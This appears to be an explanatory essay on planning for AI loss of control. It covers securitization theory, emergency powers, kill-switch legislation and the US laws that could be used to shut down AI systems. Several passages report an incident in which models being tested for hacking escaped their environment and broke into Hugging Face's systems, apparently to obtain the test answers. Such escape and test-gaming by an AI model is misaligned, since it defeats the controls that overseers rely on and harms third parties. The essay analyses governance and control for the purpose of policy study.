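# Risks of planning for AI loss of control: securitization and emergency powers

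## What is a plan for AI loss of control, and why do some people object to writing one?

A plan for AI loss of control, written in advance by a government or a company, sets out who does what if people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Governments keep similar plans for pandemics, cyberattacks and nuclear accidents, and over the past few years researchers have urged them to write one for AI. Some officials have started to do so. China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and one of its standards committees issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025.

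People can object to such plans even if they think AI is dangerous. They worry that a plan could itself do harm, for example by introducing emergency powers or broad surveillance, or by handing the issue to security agencies. How justified this worry is depends first on what "loss of control" means, and then on what the plan contains.

### What counts as loss of control

RAND, an American research institute, proposed a definition of AI loss of control in July 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Deliberately using a model to write malware falls outside this definition, however bad the result, because the model is doing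 what a person wants.

Other definitions of loss of control differ widely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected them and found no consensus. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, limits the term to systems with "no clear path to regaining control", while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for cases in which people regain control. Only some researchers tie the idea to machines more intelligent than humans. A US Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is much broader than any of these. Its definition includes a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which, read literally, covers a customer-service chatbot that grants a refund against company policy.

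Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) draws 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works and grades each by how much harm it does and how hard it is to interrupt. The mildest cases, called "deviation", cause some harm or inconvenience but fall below the economic threshold at which US security agencies treat an event as a national one. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, and Apollo's example is human extinction. Apollo acknowledges that the boundaries between these categories are inexact.

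The choice of definition became a practical matter in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models being tested for hacking skill had left their test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently trying to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the immediate consequences as limited. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the incident in their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

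Booth cites observers who call the intrusion the first real-world loss of control. It easily meets the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, because the models went beyond the scope their operators intended. It fits poorly with the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. That definition requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", and Hugging Face's own security team stopped the intrusion. On Apollo's scale, it looks like a deviation. The kill-switch bill has one of the broader definitions, covering scenarios in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend, as Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*.

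A statute can use a definition as a trigger, the condition that must be met before an official may use a power. A broad definition then makes the power easy to invoke, whereas in a research paper it would only affect how cases are classified.

### Four things that people call planning

People use the word "planning" for a written plan, a standing legal power, a technical means of shutdown and a practice exercise. Those who object to one of these often criticize all four.

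A plan is a document that assigns tasks, names the signal that starts them and cites the legal authority for each. It cannot create authority that the law does not already give. The procedure for writing one is well established. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) directs planners to survey the threats, set objectives, develop courses of action, draft the plan and then look for risks to the plan itself.

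Unlike a plan, a legal power lets an official give orders that others must obey. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Such a power can exist without an AI plan. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public.

The technical means is the switch, the developer's ability to throttle, suspend or stop a model. Lieu and Moran's bill would require the largest developers to maintain this ability. An order is useless if nobody can carry it out, while a developer can use its own switch without an order. Some of the fiercest criticism of the bill concerns only the switch. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece, likens a mandatory switch to the encryption chip that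 the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access in 1994. The piece concedes that the analogy has limits, since the chip exposed private messages and an AI switch would threaten the availability of a service. The risk that an attacker may also find the switch is an engineering problem and not a reason to leave a plan unwritten.

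An exercise is a rehearsal for a crisis. In RAND's Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) series, participants play a committee of the US National Security Council, receive a crisis scenario and recommend what the government should do. Participants learn from the exercise, but it does not change the law. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) advises the US government on plans with triggers, staffed hotlines, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies. These are separate recommendations, and a government could adopt any one without the others.

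The smallest plan would be a page with the name and telephone number of the person on duty at each large AI developer, each cloud provider and the responsible government office. It would probably have been of some use in July 2026, when Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew that the models were OpenAI's. The page authorises people only to make a call. By contrast, under a law that lets an official switch off a data centre, a mistaken judgement could halt the business of a company and of everyone else who rents machines in the building.

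Fears about emergency powers, and about seizure of compute (the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI), apply fully to the law and hardly at all to the page of telephone numbers. The fear about security agencies applies mainly to the law, but also a little to the page, since whoever holds it will tend to hear of an incident first. Neither plan involves much surveillance in itself, but the official might need more of it to know when to act. The complaint about credibility applies about equally to both, because a ministry that presents a telephone list as a defence against rogue AI can look foolish even if it has no new powers.

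Critics can fairly reply that the four are not always separate. If a planner writes "the minister orders the data centre to close" and no law allows that order, the sentence becomes an argument for passing such a law.

### What the planners ask for

Somani and colleagues begin with the difficulty of detecting a loss of control. Developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Anyone can modify an openly released model without its developer seeing. There is also no agreement on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs would be best. Somani and colleagues therefore want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it. They also want researchers to build more reliable benchmarks and governments to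 improve information sharing, including by tracking compute.

Detecting a warning sign is of little use if the person who sees it does not know whom to tell. RAND found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and it asks developers to write escalation protocols and practise them. It also asks governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who raise the alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports this part of the argument. It reported in August that trouble had been visible inside the company well before the intrusion.

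They are less confident about containment. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and containment may fail altogether if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. They ask developers to prepare fast, flexible measures, and want developers, government departments and national AI safety institutes to coordinate across sectors and borders. Very few of these recommendations would create emergency powers. Tracking compute and mandatory reporting would probably need legislation, but neither would authorize officials to switch anything off.

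Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, goes much further. It covers how to respond once a system is already out of control, leaving detection aside. The response depends on the cause. If control is lost by accident, for instance because many AI systems interact faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance and quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. If a system is actively working against its operators, officials would instead follow an escalation ladder, an idea from nuclear strategy, taking deliberate measures step by step and keeping each in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

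Severity then sets how far the response may go:

- Class 0 stays within a single data centre.
- Class 1 reaches computing clusters, cloud regions and networks, and includes national "emergency compute allocation controls".
- Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity, with harm to the medical, food and water supplies of perhaps billions of people.

Under the rule of proportion, the harm needed to justify a class of measures should be of about the same order as the harm those measures would do. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could install circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas preparing the escalating measures is politically hard and requires "national security-level authorization frameworks".

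The framework's weak point is verification. Class 2 requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but the framework does not cover how to verify threats, and according to a footnote, such confidence may not come quickly. The same footnote adds that protocols may be needed to make shutdown the default when nobody can reach the infrastructure's operators. People who fear emergency powers have more reason to worry about that footnote than about all of RAND's recommendations together.

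Some supporters of preparation want less than this. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025), for example, asks the federal government to build up incident response and readiness "without overregulating".

### The objections

The people who object come from several camps and would agree on little else.

Civil libertarians tend to object first to emergency powers. An executive that can act fast in a crisis also decides, in practice, when there is a crisis, and a term as loose as "loss of control" gives it plenty of room to declare one. The CyberScoop piece argues mainly from security and competitiveness, but it similarly objects that the kill-switch bill would give a federal cybersecurity agency "far too much discretion" to decide what counts as a frontier AI risk.

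Many of the same people also worry about surveillance, because detecting a loss of control early requires monitoring. Tracking compute shows who is running large computations, and Wasil and colleagues would place government auditors with privileged access inside AI companies. But capable models also run outside those companies, on hardware that customers and hobbyists control, and people fear that monitoring would extend to that hardware.

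Security scholars object to who would be in charge. Their theory of securitization holds that once an audience accepts an issue as a threat to survival, it accepts measures that ordinary politics would reject. They can point to the roles given to security officials so far. The kill-switch bill gives the decision to Homeland Security, which would have to consult the country's intelligence chief and the Commerce Department, and in RAND's exercise the players act as a committee of the National Security Council.

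Free-market analysts see a danger to property. They worry that a government that can deny a developer the use of its chips in an emergency is close to being able to requisition them, and Gruetzemacher's word "allocation" already implies deciding who uses the chips. AI safety researchers who take loss of control seriously but also fear concentrated power object too, because whoever controls a country's compute in a crisis may also control its strongest AI, and may be slow to give up that control. Gruetzemacher partly shares this concern, writing that a recovery that concentrates power would be inadequate.

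Critics of existential-risk talk think officials will lose credibility. Experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and a government that prepares publicly for one that never happens may not be believed the next time. Stix and colleagues, who favour planning, also warn of "crying wolf". The law professor Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, adds that alarm can benefit AI companies, because calling a model too powerful to contain also advertises it. Klonick argues that OpenAI lowered its own safeguards and misconfigured its own containment in July, and that a kill switch would fix neither problem. The essay's remedies include independent audits, liability for harm to third parties and mandatory incident reporting,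 the last of which is also on RAND's list.

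## What changes when AI is treated as a security threat?

Officials call many problems serious without suspending any rules to deal with them. The best-known account of how a problem turns into an emergency comes from the Copenhagen School, a group that formed around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute in the 1990s. Much of the worry about handing the problem of AI loss of control to security officials draws on the group's work.

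In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that saying the word "security" is an act, like making a promise or a bet. When a state representative calls a development a security problem, the state claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned this idea into a general framework in *Security* (1998).

Securitization theory does not address whether a threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Most societies tolerate the accidents, while governments have cited terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance, wars and the suspension of civil rights. The death tolls don't explain this difference, so securitization theorists study what people in authority said and who believed them.

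### One sentence from a plan

The process starts when a speaker with some authority, such as a minister, declares that something people value faces a threat to its survival. The Copenhagen School calls the valued thing the referent object. It is usually the state, but it can also be an economy, a national identity or the climate. The speaker adds that ordinary procedures cannot cope and asks for an extraordinary measure. This is a "securitizing move", and it becomes securitization only when the relevant audience accepts it. That audience may be the public, a parliament or other officials. In an interview with Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada, Buzan described this move as a formula in which a big threat to something a group values highly leads to a call for extreme measures.

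Suppose a loss-of-control plan contains this sentence: "Because a model outside human control could threaten the nation's survival, the duty officer will call every large cloud provider, and the minister may close any data centre without waiting for a court."

The speaker is whoever issues the plan. A junior official's draft has little authority unless the minister signs it. The referent object is the nation, and the threat is to its survival. If the planner had written "could disrupt hospital bookings", the sentence would belong to ordinary civil protection, like a plan for floods. The telephone calls break no rule. The minister's power to close a data centre may not break one either, if a statute already lets officials close dangerous premises first and answer to a judge later, as many countries do with contaminated food plants. If no such statute exists, a speaker who says "without waiting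 for a court" is asking for an exemption from normal law in the name of survival, which makes the sentence a securitizing move.

It is still not securitization, because nobody outside the ministry has agreed to anything. It would become securitization if parliament passed a law on these grounds, or if the minister closed a data centre and the public and the courts accepted it. Without its first and last clauses, the sentence is only an instruction to make telephone calls, which is not securitization under any reading of the theory.

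### Why Wæver prefers ordinary politics

Wæver objects to securitization because the state and its elites decide what counts as a security problem. Arguing with them is therefore like playing a game against someone who can change the rules at any time. Wæver does not assume that they lie, but some of them will use the power for their own ends, and Wæver sees no easy way to prevent it.

Wæver's main case is Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Governments there regarded almost any contact with the West as a danger to the regime, so people who wanted change had to keep their challenges small enough to avoid a crackdown. Western governments pursuing détente tried to remove the excuse for crackdowns by reassuring those regimes. In 1989 the regimes collapsed from the centre, when their elites lost confidence and nobody wanted to be the one to call for order. Wæver summed up the lesson as "less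 security, more politics!" *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) quotes the 1998 book, which likewise treats desecuritization, the return of an issue to normal bargaining, as the preferred "long-range option".

Wæver's discussion of the environment is closer to the AI case. In the 1980s many people wanted to describe environmental damage as a security issue, because the label attracts attention and money. Wæver collected several reasons to be wary:

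- Environmental harm is mostly unintentional, whereas security has traditionally concerned a contest between opposing wills.
- The label invites a centralised response by the state, which is often a poor way to deal with pollution.
- It encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them", and so to overlook their own part in the problem.
- It tends to defend existing arrangements, including those that do not deserve it.

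Buzan thought it might be better to make producers and consumers count environmental costs than to arm the state with emergency powers.

Two of these warnings apply well to AI. Most of the people best able to contain a model work for developers and cloud providers, so a response run entirely by a ministry would probably be slow. A government looking for a foreign enemy may also pay too little attention to a domestic company's careless testing, which is roughly how Klonick describes OpenAI's part in the July 2026 incident.

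The point about intention is weaker. It applies to accidents, but Gruetzemacher's framework also covers systems that work against their operators, which resemble a contest of wills much more than acid rain does. Buzan's economic remedy is also limited here, because liability gives a developer a reason to be careful beforehand but cannot stop a model that is already copying itself between servers. Wæver concedes that securitization may sometimes seem necessary, and Critical Legal Thinking notes that some critics of the school think the climate crisis is one such case. Wæver's essay is best read as a case for ordinary politics as the default, with a warning about the consequences of departing from it.

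### Threats and risks

The distinction between a threat and a risk affects how a planner should write. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) explain that a threat implies a direct chain of causes leading to harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that could make some later harm possible. For example, "This model is attacking the power grid" describes a threat, and "Models with this level of hacking skill are being tested on poorly isolated machines" describes a risk.

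People tend to respond differently to threats and risks. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a scheme from earlier work on climate policy in which threat language justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival, while risk language justifies precautions such as safety margins and better governance. In ordinary politics, people trade one good off against another.

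A plan for loss of control will usually include some measures that treat AI as a risk and others that treat it as a threat. RAND's recommendations on information sharing, benchmarks and escalation protocols belong to the first group, and Gruetzemacher's most severe class of measures, which includes shutting down electricity, belongs to the second. This mix may be why supporters and critics of the same plan disagree about which kind of plan it is.

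Planners cannot avoid the whole problem by writing "risk" instead of "threat". Corry, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, took up a suggestion by other scholars that risk language makes things worse, because it allows exceptional measures to become permanent and to cover hypothetical dangers. Officials can never announce that the risk of an attack has gone, as they can when an attack ends. Hobson and Corry similarly warn that making preparedness part of security could produce a "deeper and wider" securitization than anyone wanted. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, an argument about dangerous technologies that in their view leads to surveillance of the whole planet. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who favour risk language on balance, accept that it can leave people with a constant, vague insecurity and teach them to police themselves.

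The two kinds of language therefore call for different checks. The main question about an emergency power is who can end it, while for monitoring, which has no natural end, it is how far the monitoring may spread.

### When is securitization justified, and on whose behalf?

The Copenhagen School describes how securitization happens but offers no test for when it is right. In 2011, the political scientist Rita Floyd proposed one with three conditions: the existential threat must be objective, the referent object must be morally legitimate, and the response must be appropriate to the threat. A threat is objective in this sense if it endangers the survival of an actor or an order, whether or not anyone realises it, according to E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security*.

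The invented sentence easily meets the second condition, since a nation's people have a legitimate claim to survive. A company's lead over its competitors would not qualify. The sentence does worse on the third condition because it lets the minister close "any" data centre, including those with no connection to the model. "An affected data centre" would be better. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody can show that the threat exists before an incident, and officials may have only a few hours to find out during one. Gruetzemacher's framework has the same gap. Floyd's test is useful for drafting a trigger and for judging a decision afterwards, but it would give the minister little help during an incident.

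Nathan Sears, another political scientist, was more interested in whose survival is at stake. In 2020 Sears used the Copenhagen School's framework to propose a policy of "existential security", which would make humanity's survival the goal, alongside the older ideas of national security and human security. In a dissertation completed in 2023, Sears examined why states so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise it, the great powers have some chance of agreeing when they see humanity as under threat. When each sees only its own nation as under threat, rivalry pushes them to seek power instead, and Sears considers this the main reason that past efforts failed. Buzan and Wæver had earlier suggested that the nation is usually treated as the thing to protect because, unlike humanity, it has outsiders to define itself against.

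This contrast shaped the reaction to *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as national and threat-based because it presents the United States, representing the "free world", as threatened by rivals such as China. Critics within the AI safety community drew on Sears's work to argue that calling the race with China a matter of survival helps to bring the race about, and makes a pause or a joint international project much harder to propose. Some readers disagreed. One thought political opposition to sensible action was so strong that it seemed hard to overcome without help from national security officials. Another thought Aschenbrenner's strategy was more likely right than wrong, though far from the inevitable conclusion the essay presents it as. Sears's historical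 cases support the critics on the general tendency, but they don't show how China would respond to an offer to slow down.

Hobson and Corry also distrust the appeal to humanity. Hobson works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the objection comes from inside the field. Humanity has no government, so someone has to speak for it, and they expect those who are already powerful to do so. They note that the words "humanity" and "civilisation" have often been used to exclude others and to excuse violence against them. They fear that existential security could become the practice of "a global security elite" within the existing international order. Their argument is conceptual and cites no case in which this has happened, and they credit Sears with asking the question openly.

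The choice may matter less than either side suggests when a single ministry writes the plan. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give examples of national measures that protect other people as a side effect. A government that makes its AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft also keeps those models away from criminals. The United States gave up its biological weapons to limit proliferation to its adversaries, and the world became safer from biological attack. Containing a runaway model would probably also protect other countries, since the model could spread to their networks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also describe the opposite case, in which a state that fears losing the race attacks a rival's data centres. A plan that covers only models running on domestic machines would not support such an attack.

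### How Americans in authority talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also collected data on how security language about AI is used. They gathered 25 "speech acts" from the United States, a category that includes official reports, executive orders, experts' statements and news articles. The sources were government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "threat", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

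Among government texts they found both of the languages that Corry distinguishes, and the choice seemed to depend on the institution. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, are at opposite ends:

| Share of all coded passages | Executive order (2023) | Commission report (2019) |
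|---|---|---|
| "Regulation" | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| "Militarization" | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission's report also refers to China 696 times. A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service went further, with "militarization" making up 43.7% of its codings. Most of the threat-based texts came from President Trump's first term, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells considered whether the party in power explained the difference, but they had too few documents to tell.

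Experts talked more about humanity than about the nation. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, described a catastrophic risk and called for international governance but not emergency measures. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, counted as threat-based. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, contained no security language.

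The pooled counts support only part of this picture. As expected, "regulation" appears alongside roughly 6 in every 100 uses of "risk" but only 2 in every 100 uses of "threat". However, "militarization" appears at about the same rate with both words, between 2 and 3 in every 100 uses, compared with about 7 in 100 for "adversary". Naming an enemy therefore seems to be a better sign of military thinking than using the word "threat".

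The study only included government texts if they addressed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so they cannot show how often officials discuss AI in other terms. These texts also all predate the events of 2026. The most important limitation is that the study measures what speakers said, not whether audiences accepted it. Under securitization theory, a move becomes securitization only when its audience accepts it.

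### The precedent of HIV/AIDS

People working on AIDS faced a similar choice around 2000. In January of that year, the UN Security Council met to discuss AIDS in Africa, the first time it had taken up a health problem as a matter of peace and security. Governments and UN officials began to argue that the epidemic could weaken armies and destabilise states. The political scientist Stefan Elbe used Wæver's theory to examine the consequences in a 2006 article, *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?*

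Elbe took seriously the benefits of security language, which could raise awareness among leaders who had ignored the epidemic and bring in more money for a disease that was killing millions of people a year. It would hardly matter to someone who needed treatment whether the donor acted from compassion or from fear of instability.

Describing HIV/AIDS as a security threat could also do harm. It could shift the response from civil society to armies and intelligence services, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people living with HIV. It tied aid to the donor's national interest, so the aid might stop when that interest changed. States could give their soldiers and elites priority for funding on the grounds that they keep the country secure. Presenting the disease as an overwhelming threat also worked against years of effort to persuade the public that people with HIV were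 not dangerous. Elbe saw this as a dilemma in which neither using security language nor avoiding it was clearly right.

Some of this carries over to AI. Planners who want a budget and a minister's attention will be tempted to use the same language, for the same good reason. There also seems to be a similar risk that armed forces and ministries would protect their own systems first. Stigma has a less obvious parallel. Just as people who expect the authorities to treat them as a threat have a reason not to get tested, developers who expect every reported malfunction to bring in the security services have a reason not to report one. Early warning depends on developers coming forward, so the loss of these reports could do a government more harm than the extra attention does good.

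An important difference is that the people harmed in Elbe's account were patients, many of them poor and already facing discrimination, while the direct targets of a shutdown order would be some of the richest companies in the world, with lawyers and lobbyists to defend them. The companies' customers, and people subject to any monitoring, would be less well protected.

### Security as a reason for fewer rules

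Over the past few years, security language has often been used to argue for less state control over AI, although the objection to planning assumes that it gives the state more. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and that winning will keep it safe.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States. After returning to office in 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and called its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without burdening developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Congress considered but did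 not enact a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China. Abiri argues that once politicians equate leadership in AI with national survival, being lenient towards developers becomes the only patriotic choice.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, but acknowledges that the evidence there is more circumstantial because the government deliberates in private. China's leaders also describe AI as a contest between major powers, and regulators dropped a draft licensing requirement from the final rules for generative AI they issued in July 2023. But they kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values", so the state gave up little control over what models may generate.

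It is difficult to tell how much the security argument influenced any of these cases. AI companies would want fewer rules even if China had no AI industry, and a senator who dislikes regulation may cite China simply because it is a convenient argument. But the cases show that calling AI a security matter doesn't reliably lead to more state power over developers.

Whether treating AI as a security threat leads to more restraint or less seems to depend on what the speaker names as the threat. In Abiri's examples the threat is a rival country, and safety rules get in the way of beating it. In a plan for loss of control the threat is the model itself, which favours restraint. A government can hold both views at once. The administration that threw out safety rules in 2025 used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models in June 2026. Critics of planning seldom mention the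 resulting risk that officials who believe every week of delay helps China may hesitate to order a shutdown when they should. Some ministers could be too eager to use emergency powers and others too reluctant.

### Does a plan lead to exceptional measures?

A plan would lead to exceptional measures only if someone claimed that survival was at stake, an audience accepted the claim, and officials then acted outside the normal rules.

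Many plans would not need securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that Biden's order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, and that regulators routinely demand similar reports from drug companies and the aviation industry. They think a government would probably need to securitize AI first only if it wanted to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability. Most of RAND's recommendations are much more limited than that.

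Audiences often respond to dramatic claims with mild measures. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), a study of global climate politics, found that speakers frequently used apocalyptic images, but the usual result was more risk management, and exceptional measures rarely followed. It also argues that this routine management depends on the apocalyptic language for its legitimacy, so the language still had an effect, though a less alarming one than securitization theory would predict.

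Climate change may be a poor guide to AI, though, because it develops over decades and governments cannot stop it by switching off a machine. A loss of control might unfold in hours and involve a particular data centre. Its speed and identifiable target would make it more like terrorism, which did lead to exceptional measures after 2001.

Governments can also take drastic steps without a plan, as the action against Anthropic showed. None of the research on securitization compares governments with and without plans, so evidence on whether advance plans make such steps more or less common has to come from the historical record of emergency powers.

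That research does give a reason to worry about plans that nobody argues over any more. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* discusses securitizations that an audience accepted once, or many times, and that are now so well established that officials no longer need to justify them. These are especially hard to undo because there is no fresh claim for an opponent to dispute. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, since the public cannot object to a power it has never heard of. A parliament might approve the minister's power to close data centres after a frightening incident, and officials might then renew it every year in an annex that few people read, without needing to say that the nation's survival was at stake.

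## Can a government already shut down an AI system without a plan?

The minister in the invented plan wanted to close a data centre without waiting for a court. Real ministers and presidents could try to use several existing laws to do something similar. Legislators wrote most of these laws for other purposes, such as weapons exports, foreign sanctions, radio stations, power shortages and floods, so an AI incident may not meet the conditions for using them. Even if it does, the law may not cover the right machine. In June 2026 the US government used one of these laws on two AI models, and within hours they were offline around the world.

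### What American law allows

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024), the widest survey of American powers over AI, concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would need new legislation. But stopping a single model in an emergency is a smaller task, and some of the powers in the survey could do part of it.

Export controls are probably the quickest option. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a licence for export to some or all countries. Changing the rules normally requires a public consultation, but the department can skip it by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. It sent one to the chip designer Nvidia in August 2022, covering sales of certain chips to China and Russia. To send a letter, officials must find that an activity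 might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to certain military uses, but they don't need a declared emergency or a judge's approval.

Export controls only govern who receives a technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. But a company that runs a model in the United States for American customers exports nothing, however dangerous the model is. The controls also generally exempt software that anyone can download. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because the rules restrained speech in advance. The Institute thinks the government would have a stronger case for restricting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because people cannot read them.

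The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. By the Institute's count, it was the main or only statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act since 1976. President Biden used it to require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, and the Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* suggested using it more widely on AI. It would be a poor fit for a model that an American company had built and lost control of on American servers, since neither the threat nor the transactions would be foreign. The act also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether these include model weights.

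Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (which lawyers often call section 606, after its place in the US Code) gives the president a more drastic power, which GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025) describes as little known. Once the president has proclaimed a war or a national emergency, the government may close or take over radio stations, along with any device that emits radio waves and could guide navigation from more than five miles away. The Institute thinks this wording could arguably cover most of the computers and data centres used for AI. However, no president has tried to use it that way, and the Institute doubts that courts would accept this reading. For wire networks, the section requires a war or the threat of one.

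In *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026), Ball and Frazier considered whether the president could force developers to submit models for vetting before release. They quickly dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act, because both would need strained readings that courts would probably reject. They also thought the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, was an unlikely basis. They did not shortlist export controls, which the Commerce Department used five weeks later.

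### Electricity and the courts

Unlike the other powers, the power over electricity acts on the machines themselves. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order temporary changes to the generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes this as broad discretion over almost any part of how the power system operates. Recent secretaries have interpreted it broadly. In May 2025, for example, the Energy Department ordered a Michigan utility to keep open a power plant it had planned to retire. *The President and the Power Grid* uses this case to examine how far presidents are stretching their authority over the grid.

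Energy secretaries have mostly used these orders to maintain the electricity supply. A typical order lets generators run at full output during a heat wave, without the usual pollution limits. In 2026, the department began letting grid operators tell large users, including data centres, to switch to their own backup generators when supplies were short (Spotlight PA, 2026). This is the closest the government has come to ordering data centres off the grid, but it is meant to free up electricity for other users, and the data centres keep working. PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, proposed a similar emergency procedure. According to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot, PJM said it did not yet have the authority to cut power to such sites.

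Even without these statutes, a judge can order a company to switch off an AI system. Someone has to bring a case, show a legal wrong and name a defendant who can carry out the order. American judges can issue a temporary order before hearing the other side if the harm would be immediate and irreparable. But someone still has to request it, and that person needs evidence that perhaps only the developer has.

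A group of political scientists looked at how these powers would work together in Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper that Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published on October 28, 2026. They arrange the possible responses to a loss of control as a ladder, from the most precise to the most costly:

1. The developer, or the company using the model, detects and monitors the problem.
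2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network and cancels its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The operator of the data centre shuts down the facility.
5. The authorities compel network companies to disconnect the facility.
6. A utility, a grid operator or the government cuts off its electricity.

Private companies carry out the first four steps, and the government can only ask them to unless it gets a court order. It begins to compel people at the fifth step, disconnecting a facility, which would mean reaching many separate network companies. Colgan and colleagues found the legal authorities for this step "ill-suited, untested, or both". They also concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully take the sixth step, cutting the power, at short notice. If the companies refused to act, the government's realistic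 option would be to go to court, and the electricity grid would be "at best a weak backstop".

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals deal with who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. In their main example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which modifies it and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the modified system or the hardware. The developer therefore cannot stop the system, even though it knows the most about the model. The firm and the data centre's operator can, but one may not want to, for commercial or legal reasons, and the other may be hard to reach. Officials may also take too long to agree on whether anyone has lost control at all.

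They deliberately studied a medium-sized emergency. They write that in a threat to civilisation, people might quickly disregard the legal and organisational obstacles. That is plausible, and people who fear emergency powers could take it as an argument for planning, since a lawful procedure would at least give officials an alternative to breaking the law. They could also take it as an argument against planning, since a procedure that officials expect to ignore won't restrain them much.

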